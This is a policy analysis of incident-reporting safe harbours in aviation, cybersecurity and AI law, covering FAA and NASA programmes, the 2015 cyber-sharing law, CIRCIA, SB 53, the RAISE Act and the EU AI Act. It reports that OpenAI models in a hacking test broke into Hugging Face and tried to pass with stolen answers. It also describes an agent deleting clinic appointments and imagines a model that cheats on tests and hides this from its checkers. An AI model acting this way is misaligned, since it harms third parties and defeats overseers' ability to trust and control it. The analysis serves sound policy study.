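Under the FAA's rule *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), the agency will not use data from an approved programme against the airline or its employees, except over criminal or deliberate acts. Both this rule and a separate policy on voluntary disclosure protect the company as well as the pilot. If an airline finds its own violation, tells the FAA before the agency finds out and promptly fixes the cause, the FAA will normally forgo a penalty.

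Congress and the FAA have protected safety information from public records requests piece by piece. The U.S. Code limits disclosure of material from both airline programmes. Before the FAA can protect other voluntary information, it must issue an order finding, among other things, that disclosure would discourage people from supplying it. An order issued on 28 October 2026 covers reports, risk assessments and meeting records that companies share through the US Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of government and industry. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) says that the order excludes possible crimes, intentional falsification and reckless conduct, and that the FAA may still publish findings without names. The FAA proposed the order in August 2025, so closing this one gap took more than a year even with a specific law already in place.

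These protections are still weakest in civil discovery. After an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a federal judge in Florida recognised a limited privilege for the airline's employee safety reports. After a Comair crash in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, another federal judge refused to recognise one. An airline therefore cannot be sure that its employees' reports will be kept from people who sue it.

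### When investigators' reports reach the courtroom

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States whether or not anyone reports them voluntarily. It has no power to regulate or fine. Federal law bars people from using any part of the Board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident.

Under the Board's regulations, the bar covers only the report in which the Board gives its conclusions, including the probable cause of the accident, and not the factual reports that individual investigators write. Investigators may also give evidence about what they saw, though not their opinion of who was at fault. Victims' families can use these facts, demand the airline's own records and hire experts to argue about the cause.

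The law stops a jury from simply adopting the Board's view, and it gives companies less reason to treat the investigation as preparation for a trial. Airlines and manufacturers usually help by lending the Board engineers who know the aircraft. They would be more guarded if their help could produce an official finding for a plaintiff to cite in court.

A similar rule would make a modest difference in the case of the clinic whose AI agent deleted a week of appointments. If a public board investigated and concluded that the developer had ignored a known fault, the patient's lawyer could not show the jury that conclusion, but could still demand the engineer's memo about the earlier test. The rule would give the developer a good reason to cooperate with an investigation it could not avoid, but only a weak reason to report a near miss voluntarily.

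### Just culture in Europe

Since November 2015, EU Regulation 376/2014 has required pilots, controllers, mechanics and others to report listed types of safety event within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. Their employer then has another 72 hours to tell the authorities. People may report other events voluntarily.

The regulation combines this duty with a "just culture", in which front-line staff should not be punished for actions that fit their experience and training. This does not cover gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Employers may not penalise staff for what they report. A government must not bring proceedings over an inadvertent violation it learned of only through a report, although national criminal law still applies. The protection does not apply to wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

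The American waiver binds only the FAA, so an employer that hears of the mistake can still dismiss the pilot. The European rule addresses that danger. It also shows that protection is useful even when reporting is compulsory. The authorities would rarely discover most small errors by themselves, so even a legal duty depends heavily on people's willingness to comply. But the boundary of the protection is vague, and a mechanic deciding whether to report has to guess whether an official will later call the mistake ordinary or grossly negligent.

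### How far does the comparison hold for AI?

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim of RAND, a policy research organisation, examined incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that few schemes succeed at both learning from incidents and holding someone accountable for them, because the two goals need different designs. People hesitate to report candidly to an agency that may fine them.

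In their classification, whether a scheme is designed for learning depends largely on who reports. They list four schemes that take reports from an industry's employees, three in aviation and one in rail, and judge all four to be designed for learning. Of the six that take reports from companies, they judge only three to be designed for learning. Those three are the accident board, the FAA's voluntary disclosure programme and a scheme for summaries of medical device malfunctions, and none of them gives a company immunity from private lawsuits.

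Companies also have more to lose than a pilot does, and they have more lawyers. Wei and Heim describe how American car manufacturers, when the rules on handing over defect documents were unclear, denied that defects existed or that the defects affected safety. One later recalled cars for the exact problem the regulator had identified.

The penalty the FAA waives is serious, since a suspended licence can stop a pilot from working. AI developers in the United States need no licence to train or release a model. Unless a law first creates a duty with a penalty, an AI regulator has little to waive, and the developer's main worry is a lawsuit the regulator cannot stop. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not demand the reports. This is some evidence that fear of lawsuits discourages reporting, but it covers what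 individual doctors expected to do, not what companies did.

Pilots also file reports partly to protect themselves, because the FAA may already be building a case against them. In a comment on Accascina's article, a reader named Justin Flores pointed out that controllers can see an aircraft stray without any report, whereas the public learned of the recent AI containment failures only when developers chose to disclose them. Accascina agreed, but the point is slightly too strong, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems, though other victims noticed nothing. A developer that expects nobody to find out lacks this incentive to report.

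Anonymity would also be harder to provide. NASA can hide one pilot among the thousands who write to it each month. But only a few companies train the most advanced models, so a report of the Hugging Face breach would have pointed to one of them even with every name removed. Destroying the original report, as NASA does, would also achieve less, because the developer would still hold the logs, which three US agencies ask developers to preserve in their October guidance.

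The exclusions may be the hardest part to copy. Aviation can keep near misses confidential with very little loss to injured passengers, because accidents aren't covered by the promise of confidentiality and an independent board investigates them anyway. AI has no equivalent board, so a scheme that kept serious incidents confidential could hide the only account of what went wrong. But copying the exclusion for crimes word for word could remove many of the incidents that AI developers most need to discuss, since an agent's intrusion into someone else's computer may count as a crime by its developer. A body following NASA's rules might have to send such a report to the Justice Department with the company's name on it.

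The ten-day limit would be hard to apply to a case like the visa applications, which Anthropic discovered months after its model sent the first one. Under the FAA's test, the ten days would start when Anthropic should have known, and a company that stores complete records of what its agents do might struggle to argue that it could not have known sooner. A strict reading would encourage developers to search their logs promptly, but it would also deny protection to a company that searched old records and found something embarrassing, as Anthropic did in July.

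Railways are much more like aviation than AI is, yet even they struggled to copy the system. NASA also runs a confidential scheme for railway workers, but by 2022 only 23 of about 800 American railway companies had joined, and some withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Railway workers can use the scheme only if their employer has joined, while any pilot can report to NASA without permission. A trusted recipient is evidently not enough if companies can prevent their staff from taking part.

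Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would join more readily. The companies compete fiercely and are reluctant to share the technical details others would need to learn from a failure. They have almost no unions to sit on an airline-style review committee, and a regulator that worked as closely with them as the FAA does with airlines might come to serve their interests. Pilots at rival airlines fly the same types of aircraft into the same airports, so a warning about one painted X is useful to all of them. AI systems differ more, and general-purpose models can fail in any industry that uses them. Still, some lessons apply across companies, as when Anthropic found its July incidents by looking for what OpenAI had just described.

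The FAA's voluntary disclosure policy is a closer match for AI than the better-known NASA system because it deals with companies and requires them to fix what they report. Under a similar policy, the clinic's developer would have avoided a penalty if it had reported and fixed the fault when it first appeared in testing, but it could still have been sued.

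## How does cybersecurity law protect companies that share?

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets a company share technical details of a cyberattack with the government or other companies without being sued for doing so. It also keeps those details out of public records and limits how regulators can use them. But people can still sue the company over the attack itself, and the law covers few of the ways an AI system can fail. A 2022 law goes further by keeping companies' reports out of court, but the government has still not finished the rule needed to put it fully into effect.

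### The worm that the banks saw first

On 4 May 2000, a computer worm spread around the world in emails with the subject line ILOVEYOU. Opening the attachment, which posed as a love letter, sent copies to everyone in the recipient's address book. The worm reached Asia during office hours, while most Americans were asleep. An association of American financial firms posted an alert to its members at about 3 a.m. Washington time, according to testimony by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

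Someone from private industry told the FBI's National Infrastructure Protection Center about an email worm at 5:45 a.m. GAO found that the centre then spent more than two hours trying to verify the tip. The centre issued a notice at 11 a.m. but gave no advice on handling the worm until 10 p.m., according to Government Executive's *Watchdog criticizes federal response to e-mail virus* (2000). Only seven of the 20 agencies GAO interviewed escaped widespread infection. The Department of Health and Human Services received about 3 million copies and needed six days to restore email across the department.

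*America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, presents the episode as an early sign of the harm that legal fears can do. It argues that before 2015, a company that reported a weakness in its systems risked exposing business secrets, facing a competition investigation or being sued by its shareholders.

The timeline supports only part of that argument. Legal fears might explain why the financial firms warned each other at 3 a.m. without warning the government directly, but not why the FBI's centre took more than five hours to pass on a warning it had already received. The centre also had few working relationships with industry. *Senate Hearing 107-366* includes a complaint that the centre had a two-way sharing arrangement with only one industry group, for electric power.

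### Industry sharing centres

The financial firms' association was an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), a membership body through which companies in one industry exchange warnings about attacks and advice on stopping them. A presidential directive in 1998 encouraged industries to set up ISACs, and electricity, aviation and healthcare are among the industries that now have one. Typically, a member describes what it has seen, the centre's analysts check it, and the centre sends the other members an alert that need not name the company attacked. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls for an AI equivalent.

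Banks compete with each other, but the same criminals attack all of them with the same tools, so a warning from one is useful to the rest. An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) also has no power to fine its members, but its membership agreement cannot bind outsiders. A customer whose details appeared in a warning could still sue, and once a warning reached a government agency, anyone could request a copy.

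Only legislation could remove those risks. *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, GAO's comments on a bill introduced in 2000, supported removing barriers to sharing between industry and government, but added that the government's computer security was poor. In 2002 Congress protected information about critical infrastructure that companies voluntarily gave to the new Department of Homeland Security. The law gave companies less protection when they warned each other.

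### What the 2015 law covers

The 2015 sharing law covers two kinds of information, which it calls cyber threat indicators and defensive measures.

A cyber threat indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" certain features of an attack or a weakness. The list includes:

- suspicious probing of a system
- a security vulnerability, or a method of exploiting one
- a trick that gets a legitimate user to let an intruder in
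- the means by which an attacker controls a compromised machine
- the harm an incident caused or could cause, including a description of stolen data.

A defensive measure detects, prevents or reduces a threat or vulnerability. During the ILOVEYOU outbreak of May 2000, a filter that blocked emails with that subject line would have qualified. The definition excludes measures that damage other people's systems or gain unauthorised access to them, such as a program that breaks into the attacker's computer to disable it.

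Both definitions depend on a third, "cybersecurity threat", which means an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. The definition does not mention AI or require a human attacker.

Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any information that it knows identifies a particular person and that is not directly related to the threat. It can do this by hand or with software. For example, if an employee receives a malicious email, the company can share the sender's address and the attachment but would normally delete the employee's name.

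Protection from lawsuits also depends on how the company sends the information. It can share with another company by any means. When it shares with the federal government, it is generally protected only if it uses the Department of Homeland Security's channel, which accepts indicators by email, web form or automated feed. Exceptions cover follow-up conversations about an indicator already shared and conversations with the company's own federal regulator about a threat. A company that instead emails a new indicator to a contact at the FBI keeps most of the other protections, but someone may be able to sue it for sending the email.

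### What the company gets in return

The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to promptly dismiss lawsuits against private companies "for the sharing or receipt" of a cyber threat indicator or defensive measure, if the company followed the law. It also protects companies that monitor information systems for threats as the law allows.

The federal government must also withhold the shared information from anyone who makes a public records request. A company does not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection by giving information to the federal government under the law. Government bodies may not use the information to regulate or penalise a company's lawful activities, though they may use it to inform new cybersecurity rules. The law also provides an exemption from competition law so that rivals can share information with each other.

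So the law combines confidentiality with use protection against regulators, and gives immunity only for the act of sharing. The case of the clinic's AI agent shows how much that leaves out. Suppose the developer sends the government a technical account of how its agent found the hospital's password and logged in:

- The hospital cannot sue the developer for sending the account, but can sue over the login.
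- The patient's lawyers can still demand the engineer's memo about the earlier test, because the law does not restrict discovery of a company's own records.
- A regulator cannot use the account to penalise lawful conduct, but the developer may get little help from that clause if the regulator thinks that the conduct was unlawful.
- Prosecutors can use the account, because the law lets the government use shared indicators to investigate and prosecute certain crimes, including computer intrusion.

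The last of these limits matters little to an ordinary hacking victim, which wants the intruder prosecuted, but a great deal to a developer whose own agent was the intruder.

The law also states that it creates no duty to share indicators, and no duty to warn anyone or act after receiving one. That partly addresses the worry that a shared database of AI incidents would expose companies to liability if they ignored other companies' reports. A plaintiff could not use the 2015 law to argue that a company had to act on a warning, but might still argue this under ordinary negligence law.

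### From a stolen password to a misbehaving model

If an intruder steals an engineer's password at an AI company and copies some files, the indicators can include how the intruder got the password, which internet addresses they used and what kind of files they copied. The company could share these indicators with its competitors the same afternoon with full protection.

Suppose a model in training learns to cheat on its tests and to hide this from the people who check its work. Other developers would want to know, since their models might be learning the same thing. But if the model has made no unauthorised effort to harm a computer system or its data, its behaviour probably does not count as a cybersecurity threat. The company could still tell its competitors, but this law would not protect it.

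The clinic's deleted appointments are harder to classify. The deletion damaged data, as a cybersecurity threat might, but the clinic had given the agent permission to manage the appointments, and a mistake by an authorised program may not count as an "unauthorized" effort to do harm.

In the Hugging Face breach, the models had no permission to enter the company's systems. The vulnerabilities they exploited and the route they took would probably count as indicators, whether Hugging Face or OpenAI shared them. But the instructions OpenAI gave the models are probably not necessary to describe the intrusion, although they would help other developers prevent similar intrusions.

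It is also unclear whether the law protects companies that share signs of distillation, in which someone sends a model large numbers of questions and uses the answers to train a competing model. The law's current definition of a threat excludes actions that only break a consumer's terms of service, and a person who distils a model through an ordinary account may have done nothing else wrong. CNAS wants Congress to protect companies that share signs of distillation, such as unusual patterns of questions.

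CNAS argues that this uncertainty discourages companies from sharing, and notes that the Department of Homeland Security's latest guidance, from November 2025, does not mention AI. Michael Daniel, who co-wrote the CNAS article and runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, took a milder view in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He said there was a good case that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires, but that the law would benefit from an update. That seems right for attacks on AI companies. It would be much harder to stretch the definitions to cover a model that deceives its testers, because the law is about computer security and the fault lies in how the model behaves.

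### How much companies used the federal channel

Automated Indicator Sharing, the automated part of the government's channel, opened in 2016. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, runs it, and joining is free. The figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
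|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The number of indicators shared depended heavily on one or two large contributors. It fell by about 92% in 2022, mostly because one federal participant stopped sharing. It rose almost tenfold in 2024 after a cybersecurity platform joined in March and began passing on its customers' data. That platform supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the collection for federal agencies.

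Participation is a better guide to whether companies found the channel worthwhile, and it fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. Companies had the same legal protection throughout, so a loss of protection cannot explain the fall. The inspector general blamed inadequate efforts to recruit participants. DHS OIG (2022) had earlier found that CISA had made limited progress in improving information quality, which would also give companies less reason to stay.

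The inspector general's office asked 135 participants for their views on the channel. Only ten replied, all private organisations. They called it useful, but satisfied participants may have been more likely to reply. The channel cost about $1 million a month to run.

The federal figures do not show that the law failed, because they leave out sharing through ISACs or directly between companies, which the law also protects. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) concluded that work under the law had "positively contributed" to sharing between the government and others, and that agencies had met its requirements for removing personal information. Those conclusions rest mainly on audits of whether agencies did what the law required, and do not compare actual sharing with what companies would have shared without protection.

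### A law on short renewals

Congress wrote the 2015 law to expire after ten years, and has struggled to renew it. The law lapsed on 30 September 2025, leaving companies without its protection for more than six weeks. Congress then restored it until 30 January 2026, let it lapse again for a few days, and on 3 February extended it to the end of September. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, described a further extension to 11 December.

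On 8 December the law was due to expire in three days. That day the House introduced a bill that would fund the government until 19 March 2027 and also extend the law, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026).

Most of the people involved want a much longer renewal. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that 35 business groups asked Congress in November to add a ten-year extension to the annual defence bill. The House version included one, but the Senate version did not. The Trump administration also wants a long renewal, and in December the White House pressed regulators to encourage more voluntary sharing, according to Geller (2026) in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*.

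The main opponent is Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law. Paul told Roll Call that he would support a long renewal if it came with an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He objects to attempts by the agency CISA to influence the removal of posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The Biden administration denied that this work infringed free speech.

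Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of confusing the agency with the law that shares its initials. The accusation has some merit, because the amendment concerns what officials say to social media companies, while the law concerns technical information about attacks. But a senator can reasonably use a bill many colleagues want as leverage for a change they have otherwise ignored. Democrats take control of the Senate in 2027, and Senator Maggie Hassan, who is expected to lead the committee, has co-sponsored a ten-year renewal.

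Information that companies shared before a lapse stays protected. Sharing during a lapse is risky because a company cannot know whether Congress will later renew the law retroactively. Peters proposed a bill that would have applied the renewal retroactively to the lapse in autumn 2025. CISA said at the time that it would keep the automated channel running regardless, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025), but this is of little use to a company whose lawyers have told it to stop sharing.

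It is unclear how much a lapse in the law reduces sharing. CNAS quotes a congressional staff member who predicted that sharing would fall by "maybe" 80 to 90% if the law expired. But in October 2026, after a year of lapses and short renewals, Daniel told Roll Call that there had not been "too much change". Daniel runs a sharing organisation and wants the law renewed, so this remark is more persuasive than it would be from an opponent. But it is only one person's impression, and companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to renew the law. Daniel also thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more.

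An AI safe harbour with an expiry date would have a similar problem, perhaps a worse one. Companies share most threat indicators within hours or days, while a developer may need months to investigate why a model misbehaved. The developer would have to decide whether to start keeping written records without knowing whether the protection would still exist when the investigation ended.

### The 2022 law on compulsory reports

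The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will instead require companies in industries such as energy, healthcare and information technology to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, and ransom payments to hackers within 24 hours. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the law to concerns that grew after major attacks, such as the one on the Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline, about the government's reliance on voluntary reports.

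Because companies will have to report, Congress gave their reports stronger protection in court. Nobody may use a CIRCIA report as evidence or demand it in discovery. The same applies to drafts and other documents a company created solely to prepare the report. But the company must still hand over its other records.

| Question | 2015 sharing law | CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company share or report? | No | Yes, if the rule covers it |
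| Can someone sue over the sharing or the report? | No | No |
| Can someone sue over the incident itself? | Yes | Yes |
| Can a plaintiff use the shared material in court? | Yes, the law does not forbid it | No, but other company records remain available |
| Can regulators use it to penalise the company? | Not for lawful activities | No, unless the regulator accepts the report in place of its own |
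| Can prosecutors use it? | Yes, for computer intrusion and some other crimes | Yes, to investigate, but not as evidence at trial |
| Can the public request it? | No | No |
| Does the company waive legal privilege? | No, if it shares with the federal government | No |

This is close to the use protection that an AI safe harbour might offer. In the clinic case, it would cover the developer's report but not the memo, because the engineer wrote the memo to work out what had gone wrong. The developer would still have a reason to avoid writing candid memos.

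CIRCIA also gives companies a reason to report on time, because they could lose protection if they do not. If CISA believes that a company has failed to report, it can ask for the information and then issue a subpoena. CISA may pass what it obtains by subpoena to regulators or prosecutors, who may use it against the company. The 2015 law has no equivalent because it does not require anyone to share.

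The duty to report is not yet in force. CISA missed its legal deadline for writing the final rule and then aimed for September 2026. *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (Paubox, 2026) reports that CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October and that who must report was still undecided. The rule was still awaiting review on 10 November, when *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that CISA had added more detail about attackers' methods to its existing incident form.

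Even when the rule takes effect, it may not require the reports that matter most for AI. CIRCIA requires the company that suffers an incident to report it. If the rule covered both Hugging Face and OpenAI, Hugging Face would probably have to report a breach like the one in July, but OpenAI might have to report only what its models had done to its own systems.

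## What do AI laws and governments offer those who report?

AI laws require companies to report only the most serious incidents, and mainly offer confidentiality in return. Under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, regulators can still use a report against the company that sent it, and injured people can still sue over the incident. In October 2026, the White House demanded reports from AI developers, and in December it told federal agencies to make voluntary reports of cyber incidents less risky. But a president can waive only the penalties that the federal government controls.

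### What California requires

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that they must report:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or copies them, and death or bodily injury results.
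- A model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It must do so by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by evading human control, or by committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
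- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

The developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the Office need only include the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

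This brevity may protect a company more than any clause in the law, but it also leaves other developers with little to learn from. The company would not have to send the state an engineer's candid memo about what went wrong, and a paragraph of plain facts gives a plaintiff little to use in a lawsuit.

SB 53's formal protection for reports is an exemption from California's public records law. The Office and the state's attorney general may still pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety, but the law does not restrict what the recipients do with the report. SB 53 also preserves every right and remedy that existed before it, so a victim can still sue.

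Only the attorney general can seek a penalty for failing to report. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, though smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report. Even for a large company, $1 million is small compared with the cost of a major lawsuit, so a company that is unsure whether an event qualifies has a financial reason to decide that it does not.

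SB 53 protects employees much better than it protects their employers. Staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that this disclosure contributed to the company punishing them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so anyway. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and monthly updates on what the company has done about them.

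None of this would help much in the case of the clinic whose AI agent deleted a week of appointments. The agent's developer probably built it on another company's model and so is not a frontier developer. If the company that trained the model heard about the patient's illness, it would have to decide whether an agent deleting appointments amounts to "loss of control", a term that SB 53 does not define. An engineer who wanted to warn the state about the fault would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, because the danger was not catastrophic.

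### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face breach. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law as a state senator, called that a mistake.

The reason lies in the definition. The breach injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion, which rules out the three categories that require harm. Only the category for deception remains, and Arnold and Llerena go through its elements:

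- **Deception of the developer.** OpenAI's models got around its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every available means of solving the task, without trying to hide what they were doing.
- **Outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour.** OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability in a closed environment. It had apparently not designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company, so the breach arguably meets this condition.
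- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest condition to meet. A breach with limited financial harm and no injuries is a long way from one that kills 50 people.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, might have come closer, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. It would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted autonomously in a way no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Reporting would still have depended on a judgement about risk, but not on deception by the model.

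California can sue a company over an incident that fell below the threshold for reporting to the state, as it did with OpenAI. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued a subpoena over a series of incidents (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). In November he sued, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the breach (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026)). Calling this a punishment for disclosure would be too strong, since Hugging Face had announced the intrusion before OpenAI said anything.

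A voluntary report might even have been less private than a compulsory one. The public records exemption covers reports of critical safety incidents, so if the breach was not one, a report about it might fall outside the exemption. OpenAI would then have had to rely on the ordinary exceptions, such as the one for trade secrets. Anyone who wanted to tell the Office about a near miss would have the same problem.

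OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the breach (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A company that has disclosed an embarrassing failure has an interest in making its competitors disclose theirs, though that is no argument against the change. By December, less than a year after the law took effect, state lawmakers wanted to review it (Lost Coast Outpost, *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?*, 2026).

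California's legislators will probably have to rewrite the threshold for a reportable incident themselves. SB 53 instructs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers, not to the definition of an incident.

### New York and Illinois

Arnold and Llerena note that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's law. The Hugging Face breach would therefore probably fall below their thresholds too.

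New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. Developers will report to the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act does not give a company immunity for what it reports.

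New York's deadline is shorter than California's but may start later. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the version of New York's law signed in December 2025 gives developers 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, while California gives them 15 days from discovering one. Suppose a developer notices strange behaviour on day 0 and concludes on day 20 that it was a critical safety incident. The New York report would be due on day 23, but a California official could argue that the developer discovered the incident on day 0 and missed the deadline on day 15. Counting from the date of the company's conclusion gives it time to investigate, but also gives it a reason to do so slowly.

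The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules, a power Arnold and Llerena consider essential because nobody yet knows which events matter most. The office cannot change the definition in the statute, but it could tell developers how it interprets terms such as "deceptive techniques", which would help companies decide whether to report.

Both states can accept federal standards in place of their own requirements. In New York, the same office can approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as strict as SB 53. A developer that opts in then meets California's requirements by following the federal standard, and breaks California law if it does not. Voluntary federal guidance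 could therefore become binding on a company that chose it. Using a federal standard would spare developers from reporting the same event twice, but it would not add any protection unless the standard itself included some.

### The EU's two reporting duties

The EU AI Act contains separate duties for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants.

The duty for general-purpose models applies to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The companies that provide these models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

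- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death or serious illness is enough to require a report, even if the model contributed only indirectly. If the clinic were in Europe and its agent ran on a model with systemic risk, the model's provider might therefore have to report the patient's illness.

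The Act does not say how long "undue delay" is, but a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025, sets deadlines. The first report is due within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for the other kinds of harm. The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The reports include an analysis of the cause, so they would contain much more than a Californian report.

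The code's five-day category expressly includes cyberattacks, and a company must report one if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that its model caused it. This gave OpenAI a reason to notify EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach even if it did not have to report the breach to California. The Act's own definition of a serious incident does not mention cyberattacks, so a lawyer could argue that the code requires more than the law does. But a company that has signed the code would take a needless risk by relying on that argument.

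The EU duty still has gaps. It covers harm that has happened, so a company need not file a separate report on each near miss. The Act also regulates models that companies place on the EU market, and the Hugging Face breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released. If that model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that the duty did not apply. Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) criticise transparency laws in general for concentrating on released models. Developers use their most capable models internally first, often with fewer safeguards, and OpenAI's failure began during such internal use.

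The Act requires authorities that receive a report to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but they may share it with regulators outside the EU under a confidentiality agreement. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to use this provision, because the AI Office may soon hold information that matters to American security. The provision also means that an American developer's report to Brussels could lawfully reach a regulator at home.

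The Act does not stop the Commission from relying on a company's report when deciding whether to impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the Commission must take into account the commitments the company made under the code. For high-risk systems, national authorities setting a fine should consider whether the company itself notified them of the violation. These are weak forms of reduced penalty, because a company cannot know beforehand how much its candour will reduce the fine. Companies in the Act's regulatory sandboxes have firmer protection, since they can avoid fines altogether if they follow the agreed plan in good faith.

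The table compares the duties.

| Law | What must a company report? | To whom? | How fast? | What protects the report? | When does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require death, injury or enormous damage | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if life is at imminent risk | Exemption from public records law | Since January 2026 |
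| New York, RAISE Act | The same four kinds | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | General public records exceptions, such as trade secrets | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Confidentiality; code commitments count when the Commission sets a fine | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
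| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authority where the incident occurred | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread violation | Confidentiality; self-reporting counts when the authority sets a fine | Originally August 2026; in 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, to December 2027 or later |

### From a demand to an invitation

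US federal policy moved quickly after the visa applications came to light in October 2026. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that notifying the government was mandatory, but no federal law then in force clearly required AI developers to do so.

Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, reported that members of Trump's AI task force met on 12 November to discuss how to get critical industries to report AI-powered attacks. They discussed how banks, energy firms and other providers of critical infrastructure could report vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief and a vice-chair of the task force, said that work was also advancing on national standards for how AI developers should disclose incidents and exchange security information.

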